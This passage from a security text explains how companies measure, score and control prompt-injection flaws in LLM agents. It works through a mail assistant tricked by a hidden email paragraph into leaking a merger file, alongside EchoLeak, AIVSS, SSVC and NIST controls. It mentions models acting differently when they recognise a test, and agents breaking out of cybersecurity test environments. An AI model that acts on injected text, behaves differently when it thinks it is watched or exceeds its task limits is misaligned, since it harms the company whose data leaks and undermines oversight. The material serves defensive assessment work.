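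The test requests can also be faulty. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model would clearly break OpenAI's rules by complying with only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Attack texts can also fool the judge, since it is a model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Gray Swan and Anthropic had to correct grading errors in a prompt-injection benchmark they used for Claude Mythos Preview, according to a reference page on the company, *Gray Swan*. Agents make judging easier in one respect, because their actions leave traces. An ordinary program can check whether the dummy file reached an outside address.

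### Updates and models that recognise a test

A success rate applies to one version of one system. If the provider replaces the model, the company rewrites the system prompt or someone connects the system to a calendar, the old rate no longer applies to the system staff are using. RAND's researchers warned that a partly patched weakness can reappear in later versions of a model.

Companies that rent a model over the internet should ask for a fixed version and notice of changes. They can also run a small set of attacks every day. If 30 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, so a daily check of this size will detect a collapse in the defences but miss a gradual decline. They should keep some of the attacks secret from whoever trains the model, because otherwise a clean result may only mean that the model has learned to refuse the emails in the test.

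A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. What a model infers about its surroundings can change what it does. Claude Mythos 5, for example, stopped its attack only when the evidence that its target was real became unambiguous.

A model that suspects a test might look safer than it is because it examines every email for tricks, or less safe because it forwards an obviously fake merger file, knowing that no harm could result. Assessors can reduce this problem by placing attacks among weeks of realistic mail, with plausible names and documents. They can also run the same attack in an obviously artificial inbox and a realistic one. If the success rates differ, the rate from the realistic inbox is the better guide to what a stranger could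 achieve.

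## Scoring severity

The assessors have shown that the stranger's email can make the mail assistant send out the merger file, and they have measured how often the attack works. The company must now decide how urgent this problem is compared with its others. Most security teams make such comparisons with a CVSS score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 to 10 as Critical.

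### The CVSS 4.0 base metrics

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, divides its questions, called metrics, into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself. Threat metrics cover whether attackers are exploiting it, and environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. Supplemental metrics add information, such as effects on physical safety, without changing the score. Published scores usually use only the base metrics.

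Five of the eleven base metrics rate how hard the attack is. The other six rate harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any "subsequent" systems that the attack reaches. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* explains that these separate ratings replace an older metric called Scope. The table applies the permitted values from Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* to the mail attack.

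| Metric | Possible values | Mail attack | Forced or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network | Forced |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low, High | Low | Judgement |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None, Present | None | Judgement |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None, Low, High | None | Forced |
| User Interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | Passive | Judgement |
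| Vulnerable system: confidentiality (VC) | High, Low, None | High | Judgement |
| Vulnerable system: integrity (VI) | High, Low, None | None | Judgement |
| Vulnerable system: availability (VA) | High, Low, None | None | Forced |
| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability (SC, SI, SA) | High, Low, None | None for all three | Judgement |

Some of the choices are forced because the email arrives over the internet, the stranger has no account at the company, and the assistant keeps working after the theft.

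User Interaction is harder to rate. "Passive" applies when someone triggers an attack during ordinary work, and "Active" when they take a deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning. An employee who asks an assistant to summarise new mail fits "Passive". If the assistant summarised it every morning without being asked, the value would be "None".

Rapid7 (2023), a security company, explains that Attack Complexity covers the defences an attacker has to get past, and Attack Requirements covers other conditions the attack depends on. An assessor could choose High complexity if the stranger has to get around a good mail filter. CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate, and the model's randomness fits neither of these two metrics well. If an email works only three times in ten, the stranger can easily send it again, so Low complexity is reasonable.

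The assessor also has to decide where the loss occurs. The merger file comes from the company's document store, which could count as part of the assistant or as a separate system.

With the choices in the table, the attack has this description, called a vector:

```
CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N
```

The score is 7.1, or High. Version 3.1 of CVSS puts a number on each value and combines the numbers in a formula. Version 4.0 instead starts from a table of scores that experts assigned to groups of similar vectors, then makes a small adjustment. A single change can therefore move the result a long way:

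| Change to the mail attack's vector | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1, High |
| The assistant reads mail without a request (UI:N) | 8.7, High |
| The attacker has to get around a filter (AC:H) | 6.0, Medium |
| The loss belongs only to the document store (VC:N, SC:H) | 6.3, Medium |
| Both systems suffer a serious loss (SC:H) | 8.3, High |
| Both systems suffer a serious loss, and the assistant reads mail without a request | 9.2, Critical |

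Other choices don't change the score. If the assessor counts a note planted in the assistant's memory as a low loss of integrity, the score is still 7.1.

The threat metrics affect severity more than most published scores indicate. If the only known exploit is the assessors' own proof of concept, recording that fact lowers the score from 7.1 to 5.7.

### EchoLeak and its two scores

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is a real vulnerability that closely resembles the one in the mail assistant. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces a social media post that credits the research group Aim Labs with the discovery. The post describes a malicious email that sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. Copilot's retrieval system then copies the email into the context window, where its text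 can cause the assistant to leak internal data.

According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of real attacks. Its discoverers called this type of flaw an "LLM Scope Violation" because the model reveals internal data that the attacker has no right to see.

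Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) both used CVSS 3.1 to score the EchoLeak vulnerability, but Microsoft gave it 9.3 (Critical) and the NVD gave it 7.5 (High). They disagreed on two of the eight metrics, according to the copy of the record in the public database GCVE (2025).

| CVSS 3.1 metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low |
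| Privileges Required | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |

Version 3.1 calculates one number for how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and another for its impact. A changed scope means that the harm reaches beyond the part of the system with the flaw, and it increases the total:

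```
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

NVD:        3.6 (impact) + 3.9 = 7.5
Microsoft:  1.08 × (4.7 (impact) + 3.9) ≈ 9.3
```

Combining Microsoft's scope rating with the NVD's integrity rating would give a score of 8.6, so scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for the other 0.7.

Neither choice is clearly wrong. Copilot and the documents it searches belong to the same Microsoft product, which supports the NVD's view that the harm stayed within one system. But a customer may think of mail, chat and documents as separate systems, and Microsoft knows best how it divides them internally. The integrity rating is harder to defend because the public record covers only information disclosure.

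The NVD and Microsoft both set User Interaction to "None", which is also debatable because the attack needs someone to ask Copilot a question. Counting that as required interaction would lower the NVD's score to 6.5 (Medium) and Microsoft's to 8.2 (High). CVSS 4.0 has a "Passive" value for such cases, but *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the flaw's 4.0 score as pending.

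Another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53787, also let attackers obtain information. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists it at 7.5, with the same base vector that the NVD gave EchoLeak. A team that compared this score with Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak might conclude that EchoLeak was much more severe, when the gap came mainly from how people answered two questions.

The two flaws do differ on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a separate measure that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. The estimate was about 7.2% for EchoLeak in November 2026 and 0.7% for the other flaw in August. These figures need careful interpretation because EchoLeak's estimate came 18 months after Microsoft fixed the service.

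### How consistently people and models apply CVSS

Disagreements like the one between Microsoft and the NVD are common in ordinary software too. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed even their own CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Attack Vector and Privileges Required caused particular trouble, although both are easy to rate for the mail attack.

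Jafarikhah and colleagues tested whether language models could do better by giving six models the text descriptions of more than 31,000 CVE records and asking them for the value of each CVSS 3.1 metric. The table compares GPT-5, the strongest model overall, with a method that always guesses the most common value.

| Metric | Always guessing the most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% correct | 84.7% |
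| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 hardly improved on guessing for Attack Complexity, and it got Scope wrong in almost a quarter of cases. A vector is right only if every metric is right, so small errors add up. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all six of these metrics right for only about 28% of records.

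Newer models may do better, but part of the problem is the descriptions. The models often failed on the same records, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that many descriptions were ambiguous or left out necessary context. EchoLeak's description is one sentence long and doesn't explain how the attack starts or which systems it reaches. The experiment also treated the scores in the CVE records as correct, so some of the scores counted as errors may have been reasonable.

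Scores for attacks on LLMs are also too similar. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, cite a study by Bahar and Wazan that found too little variation in CVSS 3.1 metrics across attacks on LLMs. This happens because many such attacks arrive over a network and need neither an account nor special conditions, so they get the same values for most of the metrics.

CVSS 3.1 also lacks metrics for some LLM system failures. An attacker can run up a company's bill with expensive requests, or trap an agent in an endless loop of tool calls. Assessors must score both with metrics designed for other software, which largely obscures the differences between them.

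### How AIVSS adds an agent's capabilities

AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities. OWASP, which published version 0.8 in March 2026, justifies the extra amount by comparing the same SQL injection flaw in a simple reporting tool and in an agent. The agent can do more with the flaw because it can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

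The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column is one plausible rating of the mail assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in tests or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful tools | 0.5 |
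| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses ordinary language to search and answer | Ordinary language directs its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict safeguards | Wide variation with weak safeguards | 1 |
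| Opacity | Complete logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed identity | A few limited changes | Can take on roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents | 0 |
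| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, control flow or code | 0 |

The factor sum is the total, here 6.5. The score then follows from two formulas:

```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. An assessor who has no better information uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00. The result is rounded to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

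In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database from which a company's public relations agent retrieves information, and the agent leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the factor sum is 7.5:

```
uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555
AIVSS  = (5.8 + 3.0555) × 1.00 = 8.8555, or 8.9
```

The flaw's rating rises from Medium to High. The mail attack, which has a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 6.5, also scores 8.9. If another assessor rates the assistant's tools at 1 instead of 0.5, the attack's score rises to 9.1, which makes it Critical.

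### What the AIVSS formula does to the scores

With a factor sum of 7.5, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the two formulas reduce to one:

```
AIVSS = 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS
```

The agent's capabilities supply most of the score, regardless of the flaw. Each CVSS point adds only 0.27. Even a flaw with a CVSS score near 0 gets about 7.3 (High), so the result can only be High or Critical.

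Safeguards squeeze the scores in the other direction:

| Safeguards | CVSS 0.1 | CVSS 5.8 | CVSS 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 7.3, High | 8.9, High | 10.0, Critical |
| Partial | 6.1, Medium | 7.4, High | 8.3, High |
| Strong | 4.9, Medium | 5.9, Medium | 6.7, Medium |

With strong safeguards, no score can exceed 6.7 (10 × 0.67). For an agent with this factor sum, a trivial flaw and the worst possible one are then both rated Medium. The cap also conflicts with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", since a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 can receive a much lower final score.

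In OWASP's ten examples, the severity bands distinguish the flaws less under AIVSS than under CVSS. Under CVSS, three of the flaws are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. Only one pair changes order, from 7.4 and 7.1 under CVSS to 9.3 and 9.4 under AIVSS, although OWASP says the calculation can substantially reorder findings. Both AIVSS scores are Critical, and OWASP tells assessors to ignore differences within a band.

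The ratings leave room for disagreement. In one example, an attacker gradually changes a long-running assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. The example rates self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. But OWASP's scale reserves that value for agents that can change their tools, control flow or code. A rating of 0.5 would lower the final score to 6.7, which is Medium instead of High.

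OWASP's scoring method counts some capabilities twice. It tells assessors to include everything the agent can reach through its tools and connections when they rate harm to subsequent systems in CVSS. The factors for tools and multi-agent interaction then raise the score again for the same reach. An approval step can also lower the score twice, by reducing the autonomy rating and improving the mitigation factor.

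OWASP anticipates the objection to large uplifts, saying that when the uplift far exceeds the CVSS score, the agent's deployment is the main source of risk, so the company should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on a patch. This advice is sensible for prompt injection, which a patch rarely removes, but it works less well for ordinary bugs. If a patch completely removes a bug, that risk is gone however powerful the agent is, yet the formula would still give 7.3 for a CVSS score of 0.

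OWASP also defends the high default for the threat multiplier. It sees little practical difference between a demonstration and a real attack, because attackers can reuse a prompt injection without writing a program and AI can help turn a published description into a working attack. These are fair reasons to think an attack is easy, but they don't show that attackers will attempt one. By contrast, CVSS 4.0 lowers the mail attack's score by 1.4 points when only a proof of concept exists.

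OWASP describes the 0.67 factor as a provisional figure that contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work. It caps the reduction because it reasons that no safeguard can eliminate the risk from an unpredictable agent. Even this limited reduction is hard to get, since a safeguard counts as strong only if someone has validated it and it works consistently under real conditions.

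OWASP also warns that its scores are not interval data, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, and it tells assessors not to average them. But the formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10, adds up the ten ratings and multiplies the results, which makes sense only if equal differences in score represent equal differences in harm. It also gives long-term memory the same weight as the ability to rewrite code. CVSS 3.1 does similar arithmetic, but the problem matters more in AIVSS because the calculation determines each finding's band, and OWASP asks assessors to rely on the bands.

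AIVSS can still be useful if an assessor reports the ten ratings next to the unmodified CVSS score. For the mail assistant, the ratings point to unapproved sending and long-term memory as things to change, which the combined score of 8.9 does not show. A combined score also can't be calculated for EchoLeak unless someone rescores that flaw, because OWASP does not allow CVSS 3.1 scores as a starting point.

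### Scoring a whole attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi score an attacker's whole route to a goal rather than each flaw separately. They applied the method to the design of a healthcare assistant and considered three goals an attacker might have: interfering with treatment, stealing patient records or blocking access to them. For each goal they drew an attack–defence tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead to the goal and the safeguards that could stop them.

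The method gives each attack step a CVSS 3.1 exploitability score, based on a similar published vulnerability where possible. It uses the easiest step's score when an attacker can choose between several steps, and the hardest step's score when the attacker needs all of them. It counts harm only once, at the attacker's goal, so if an attacker steals a password to get a record, only the theft of the record counts as harm.

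In the worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection to interfere with treatment. The attacker first needs control over what reaches the model, and has five ways to get it:

```
control of the input:  max(2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07, 2.22) = 3.89
prompt injection:      3.89
whole path:            min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89
score:                 3.60 (impact) + 3.89 ≈ 7.5
```

The method is most useful for comparing safeguards. Defences around the prompt lower the path's exploitability to 2.22, for a score of 5.9. Securing all five entry points lowers it to 1.62, for a score of 5.3. Doing both gives no further reduction, because the hardest step already determines the result. A hospital with a limited budget could use this comparison to avoid paying for two defences when one is enough, although a second defence is still valuable if the first might fail.

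Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that many of the paths score about 7.5. They attribute this to their choice of serious network attacks, with no safeguards in place at the start, and recommend looking at how much each safeguard lowers the score. This helps a team compare defences, but not decide which of several paths that score about 7.5 to deal with first.

Scoring a path by its easiest or hardest step also discards information. A path with five moderately difficult steps scores the same as a path with one, although an attacker is more likely to fail on the longer path. When there are equal numbers of easy and complex entry routes, the method treats the next step as complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this choice conservative, but it lowers the score.

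The mail assistant would need a different tree. Anyone can send an email, so the stranger doesn't need to steal a password or intercept a connection, and securing those routes would not stop the attack. If the assistant reads mail automatically, the theft scores 7.5 by this method. An approval step counts as required user interaction and lowers the score only to 6.5, even if careful employees would stop every suspicious message.

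### CORTEX and the weight of context

CORTEX (Composite Overlay for Risk Tiering and Exposure) is designed to score risk as well as severity. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. It rates each group's likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often the group appeared, and its impact from 1 to 5.

The method converts the product of likelihood and impact into a number U between 0 and 1. It then adds ratings for the sensitivity of the setting (C), the level of regulation and oversight (G), technical exposure (T), public exposure (E) and the risk that remains after safeguards (R):

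```
U     = 1 − e^(−k × likelihood × impact)
score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R
```

The constant k controls how quickly U rises. The final step repeats the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different inputs to show how much the score could vary.

For a general-purpose chatbot, prompt injection scores 0.756 out of 1, and discriminatory outcomes score highest at 0.770. Two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438 because the five context ratings add that much to every group. AIVSS has the same weakness, in that a dangerous setting produces a substantial score even when the problem itself contributes nothing.

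The curve also works against its stated purpose. Muhammad and colleagues want scores to rise disproportionately for the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact. In their results, raising the product of the two from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. The formula therefore separates serious problems from one another much less clearly than minor ones.

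Organisations with externally audited AI management also get a higher oversight rating, which raises their risk score. A company shouldn't appear riskier because it has passed an audit, even if strict oversight may be a sign that a system is dangerous. Repeating the calculation 10,000 times can't correct any of this, since every repetition uses the same formula.

### SSVC and decisions without a number

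Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The assessor answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. In CISA's version, the actions range from "Track" (watch for developments) to "Act" (fix the flaw as soon as possible).

CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for many CVE records. For EchoLeak, GCVE lists that there is no known exploitation, that attackers could automate the attack, and that the technical impact is "total". The remaining questions concern how much an organisation depends on the product and what harm the public could suffer, so two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw.

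A company could write its own tree for the mail assistant:

1. Are attackers already using this flaw? If so, switch off the sending function today.
2. If not, could a stranger use it to obtain confidential files? If so, add an approval step within a week.
3. Otherwise, deal with it in the next regular update.

The stranger's email leads to the second action. The assessor doesn't need to decide whether the document store is a subsequent system or whether to score the assistant's tools 0.5 or 1. A manager who disagrees with the result can also see which question to challenge, which is hard to do with a score of 8.9.

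SSVC's decision trees still require judgement. CISA first recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" and changed it to "total" within three days, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). SSVC normally reserves "total" for flaws that give an attacker complete control of a system or access to all its information. That test is hard to apply to an assistant whose access depends on which employee is using it. A tree also puts many findings in the same group, so a company with 200 findings to fix within a week still has to choose where to start.

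OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents and intends companies to use it with AIVSS. The method's decision tree would turn severity bands into decisions. If the tree takes those bands as its input, it will barely distinguish between findings for a powerful agent with weak safeguards, because nearly all of them would be rated High or Critical. A tree that branched directly on exploitation, approval steps and access to confidential files would avoid that problem.

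## Turning findings into security controls and legal compliance

The company has decided to add an approval step to its mail assistant within a week. To make that decision checkable, it has to write the step as a control, a safeguard that an auditor can pass or fail. "Make the model resist prompt injection" is too vague, because no auditor could tell when the company had finished. A first version of a usable control might read:

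> The software holds every message with an attachment to an outside address until the employee approves the recipient and the file.

An auditor can send the mail tool such a request directly, without involving the model, and see whether the message waits.

Companies seldom write security controls from scratch. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is the US government's catalogue of more than a thousand controls and refinements to them, which organisations adapt to their own needs. It covers both how strong a safeguard is and how much confidence people can have in it. For example, an approval step may be strong in design but deserve little confidence because nobody has tested it.

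The catalogue groups its controls into families, such as access control (AC), audit (AU), and system and information integrity (SI). A companion document defines three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

### How SAFE-AI chooses controls

SP 800-53 has no separate chapter on AI. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from MITRE, link its controls to threats from the ATLAS catalogue. US federal agencies already manage security in seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. SAFE-AI changes only the preparation, selection and assessment steps, so assessors can keep most of their usual procedures. For the mail assistant, the work would go as follows:

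1. The company brings in people who understand AI, decides how much AI risk it will tolerate, and checks whether the controls it already shares across its systems suit an AI system.
2. The team divides the system into four elements. The environment is the computers, networks and storage. The platform is the operating system, the application and the AI software. The other two are the model and the data used to train or tune it.
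3. The team looks up each relevant threat in SAFE-AI's main table, which describes the concern and lists controls for each element.
4. The team selects controls, adapts their wording and records them in a security plan. SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. If a supplier runs the model, the plan also states which part of each control the supplier handles.
5. Assessors question the people responsible for the system, check the controls and report failures. The company repairs what it can, the assessors check again, and a dated plan covers the rest.

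Three of SAFE-AI's threats describe parts of the mail attack:

| Threat | Environment | Platform | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | None | AC-6, AU-6, CM-5, SI-3, SI-4, SI-10 | None | None |
| Excessive agency | AC-6, CM-7 | AC-5, AC-6, CM-7 | CM-7 | None |
| Sensitive information disclosure | AC-4, AC-6 and others | AC-4, AC-6, AU-6 and others | AC-4, AC-6 and others | AC-4, AC-6 and others |

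All the controls for indirect prompt injection are in the platform column, which is sensible because the company can change the platform but not the provider's model. But SAFE-AI defines data as training and tuning data, so incoming email, the document store and the assistant's memory have no obvious place among the four elements. A team that follows the definitions literally could leave out the content that carries the attack. The team should explicitly list these three sources as parts of the platform.

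SAFE-AI also dates from April 2025, and its copy of ATLAS has no technique for sending data out through an agent's tools. An assessor therefore has to combine several rows to cover the whole attack.

### Four controls against the mail attack

| Control | In the mail assistant | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | The assistant cannot open confidential files while it handles mail from strangers | The search would not have returned the merger file |
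| AC-4(9), Human Reviews | An employee approves outgoing messages | The file would have stayed in the company, provided the employee refused |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Software removes invisible text from emails and checks the recipient in each request to send | This particular email would probably have failed |
| AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Staff review logs that connect each email to the searches and messages that followed | Nothing at first, but staff could have found the theft and the note in memory |

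Least privilege is the most dependable protection because it works even if the model obeys the stranger and the employee is careless. It also reduces the assistant's usefulness the most. An employee who wants help answering an outside lawyer about the merger would have to find the file without the assistant.

Human review blocks the last step without changing the assistant's access. This control, AC-4(9), is easy to miss because SAFE-AI's table links it to the permissions of office automation bots, not to prompt injection, and none of NIST's three baselines includes it. The entry on excessive agency recommends human approval for all actions. That would produce the flood of requests that Microsoft's red team used to wear people down, so the company using the assistant should ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo.

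Input validation works well for values with a known form, such as a recipient's address, which software can check against a list of approved addresses. It works less well on the text of an email. For example, a filter that blocks white text on a white background would miss the same words in black.

SI-3, which covers malicious code, is an even weaker match, because its scanners look for programs and the hidden paragraph is ordinary prose. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the controls for prompt injection offer only limited protection, because hostile text may come from any source the organisation does not control.

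Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that Steve Wilson of OWASP recommends a similar combination. Wilson would give agents read-only tools, run each request with the user's limited access, require approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and place a checkpoint between the model and other software. The checkpoint is a program that compares every request with fixed rules, so it is a natural place for both the recipient check and the approval step.

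Testing would soon show that the first version of the approval control covers attachments but not text that the assistant copies from the merger file into the body of a message. A better version would hold every message the assistant writes to an outside recipient after opening a confidential file. The software would have to record which files the assistant has opened, including in earlier sessions, because the assistant could save the text in a memory note and use it later.

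### Checking that a control works

SAFE-AI provides interview questions for assessors, with model answers. One question is what stops an LLM from having too much autonomy. The model answer is that certain processes and permissions are in place, with a blank for their names. A company could fill in the blank truthfully even if its approval step fails whenever a message has two recipients.

The questions do not always match their controls. AC-7 concerns failed login attempts, but its first two questions are about simultaneous sessions and inactive users, which other controls cover.

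NIST's companion guide to assessing controls, SP 800-53A, describes three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing. To assess the approval step, assessors could read the rule in the software, ask an employee what the approval message shows, and send the mail tool tricky requests, such as a message with a blind-copied recipient, a shared link in place of an attachment, or a recipient whose address resembles a colleague's.

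Testing a rule enforced by ordinary software outside the model takes far fewer repetitions than testing attacks on the model, because the same request should get the same result until someone changes the program. Such a control is also more reliable.

### NIST's overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST is preparing its own selections of SP 800-53 controls for AI, which it calls overlays because each adapts the general catalogue to a particular kind of system. The project was originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency replaced "AI" in the name on 20 October 2026 with "Super Intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.

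NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an LLM assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI

By the October update, NIST had listed two documents, a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The outline is an early version of material for two planned reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A (NIST (2026)). The overlays for assistants and single agents would suit the mail assistant best, but neither was available, so a company that needs controls immediately has to use SAFE-AI or select its own.

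NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes an overlay for developers that would connect SP 800-53 to existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models. Developers who already follow that guidance could then see which controls their current work supports.

The Cyber AI Profile, a separate NIST document released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the overlays as a complement to the profile. For the mail assistant, an outcome might be that the company limits access to confidential files. The overlay would then name AC-6 and explain how to apply it to an agent.

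### NIST's guidance on rogue agents

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece of 3 December, criticises a NIST publication on agents. The publication is almost certainly *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA released in October. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) had described it in similar terms. NIST's November draft taxonomy also concerns agents, but it covers attacks on them and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST).

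The October document gives ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also help companies that use them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one.

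Under this definition, the theft of the merger file is not a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. The break-ins during Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity tests fit the definition much better, and several of the practices address what went wrong there. Operators should state the limits of a task clearly, restrict network access to approved destinations where possible, and confine communication between agents to intended channels. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

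Parnes argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Its practices are written for the organisation running the agent, and include setting up a way for outsiders to report incidents and coordinating with affected parties. But a company whose systems an agent has entered may not know who runs the agent, and has to start by responding as it would to any other intruder.

### Management systems, guidance and audit criteria

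A supplier may present a certificate or name a standard as proof that its mail assistant is secure. These names refer to quite different kinds of document.

| Standard | Kind | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | How an organisation governs its AI | Published in December 2023, certificates available |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Security threats to AI systems and ways to address them | Draft international standard in 2025 |
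| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security baseline | 13 principles, from design to the end of a system's life | Published in December 2025 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Audit criteria | 243 control objectives in 18 domains | Published by the Cloud Security Alliance in July 2025 |
| AIUC-1 | Audit criteria | Security, safety, reliability and related requirements for agents | In use since 2025, with regular revisions |

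An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, chooses controls and corrects failures. A certificate is therefore good evidence that someone is responsible for dealing with assessors' findings. Because companies select their own controls and explain their choices, the certificate does not show a customer whether the company uses a particular control, such as requiring approval for outgoing messages.

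ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks such as poisoning and model theft, but it contains only recommendations, with no requirements that a company could pass or fail. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, does set requirements. These apply to AI systems in general, so a company still has to work out what a principle about limiting access means for an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

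The AI Controls Matrix breaks the work into smaller objectives and includes a questionnaire for suppliers. The matrix makes omissions easier to spot, but a supplier's answers about itself are weaker evidence than an outside test.

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance for AI agents. It requires repeated technical testing as well as document review, so it is the most likely of the five to reveal that a hidden paragraph can trigger a message. The company has a reason to test carefully if it will share the cost of failures, though it also earns money by issuing certificates. A customer still needs to know whether the tests included email and used the same tools and model version as the customer's own system.

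### What OWASP's crosswalk proves

A company subject to several of these standards would rather not assess the same approval step separately for each one. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. The lists cover risks to LLM applications, agents and data. The frameworks include NIST and ISO documents, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act.

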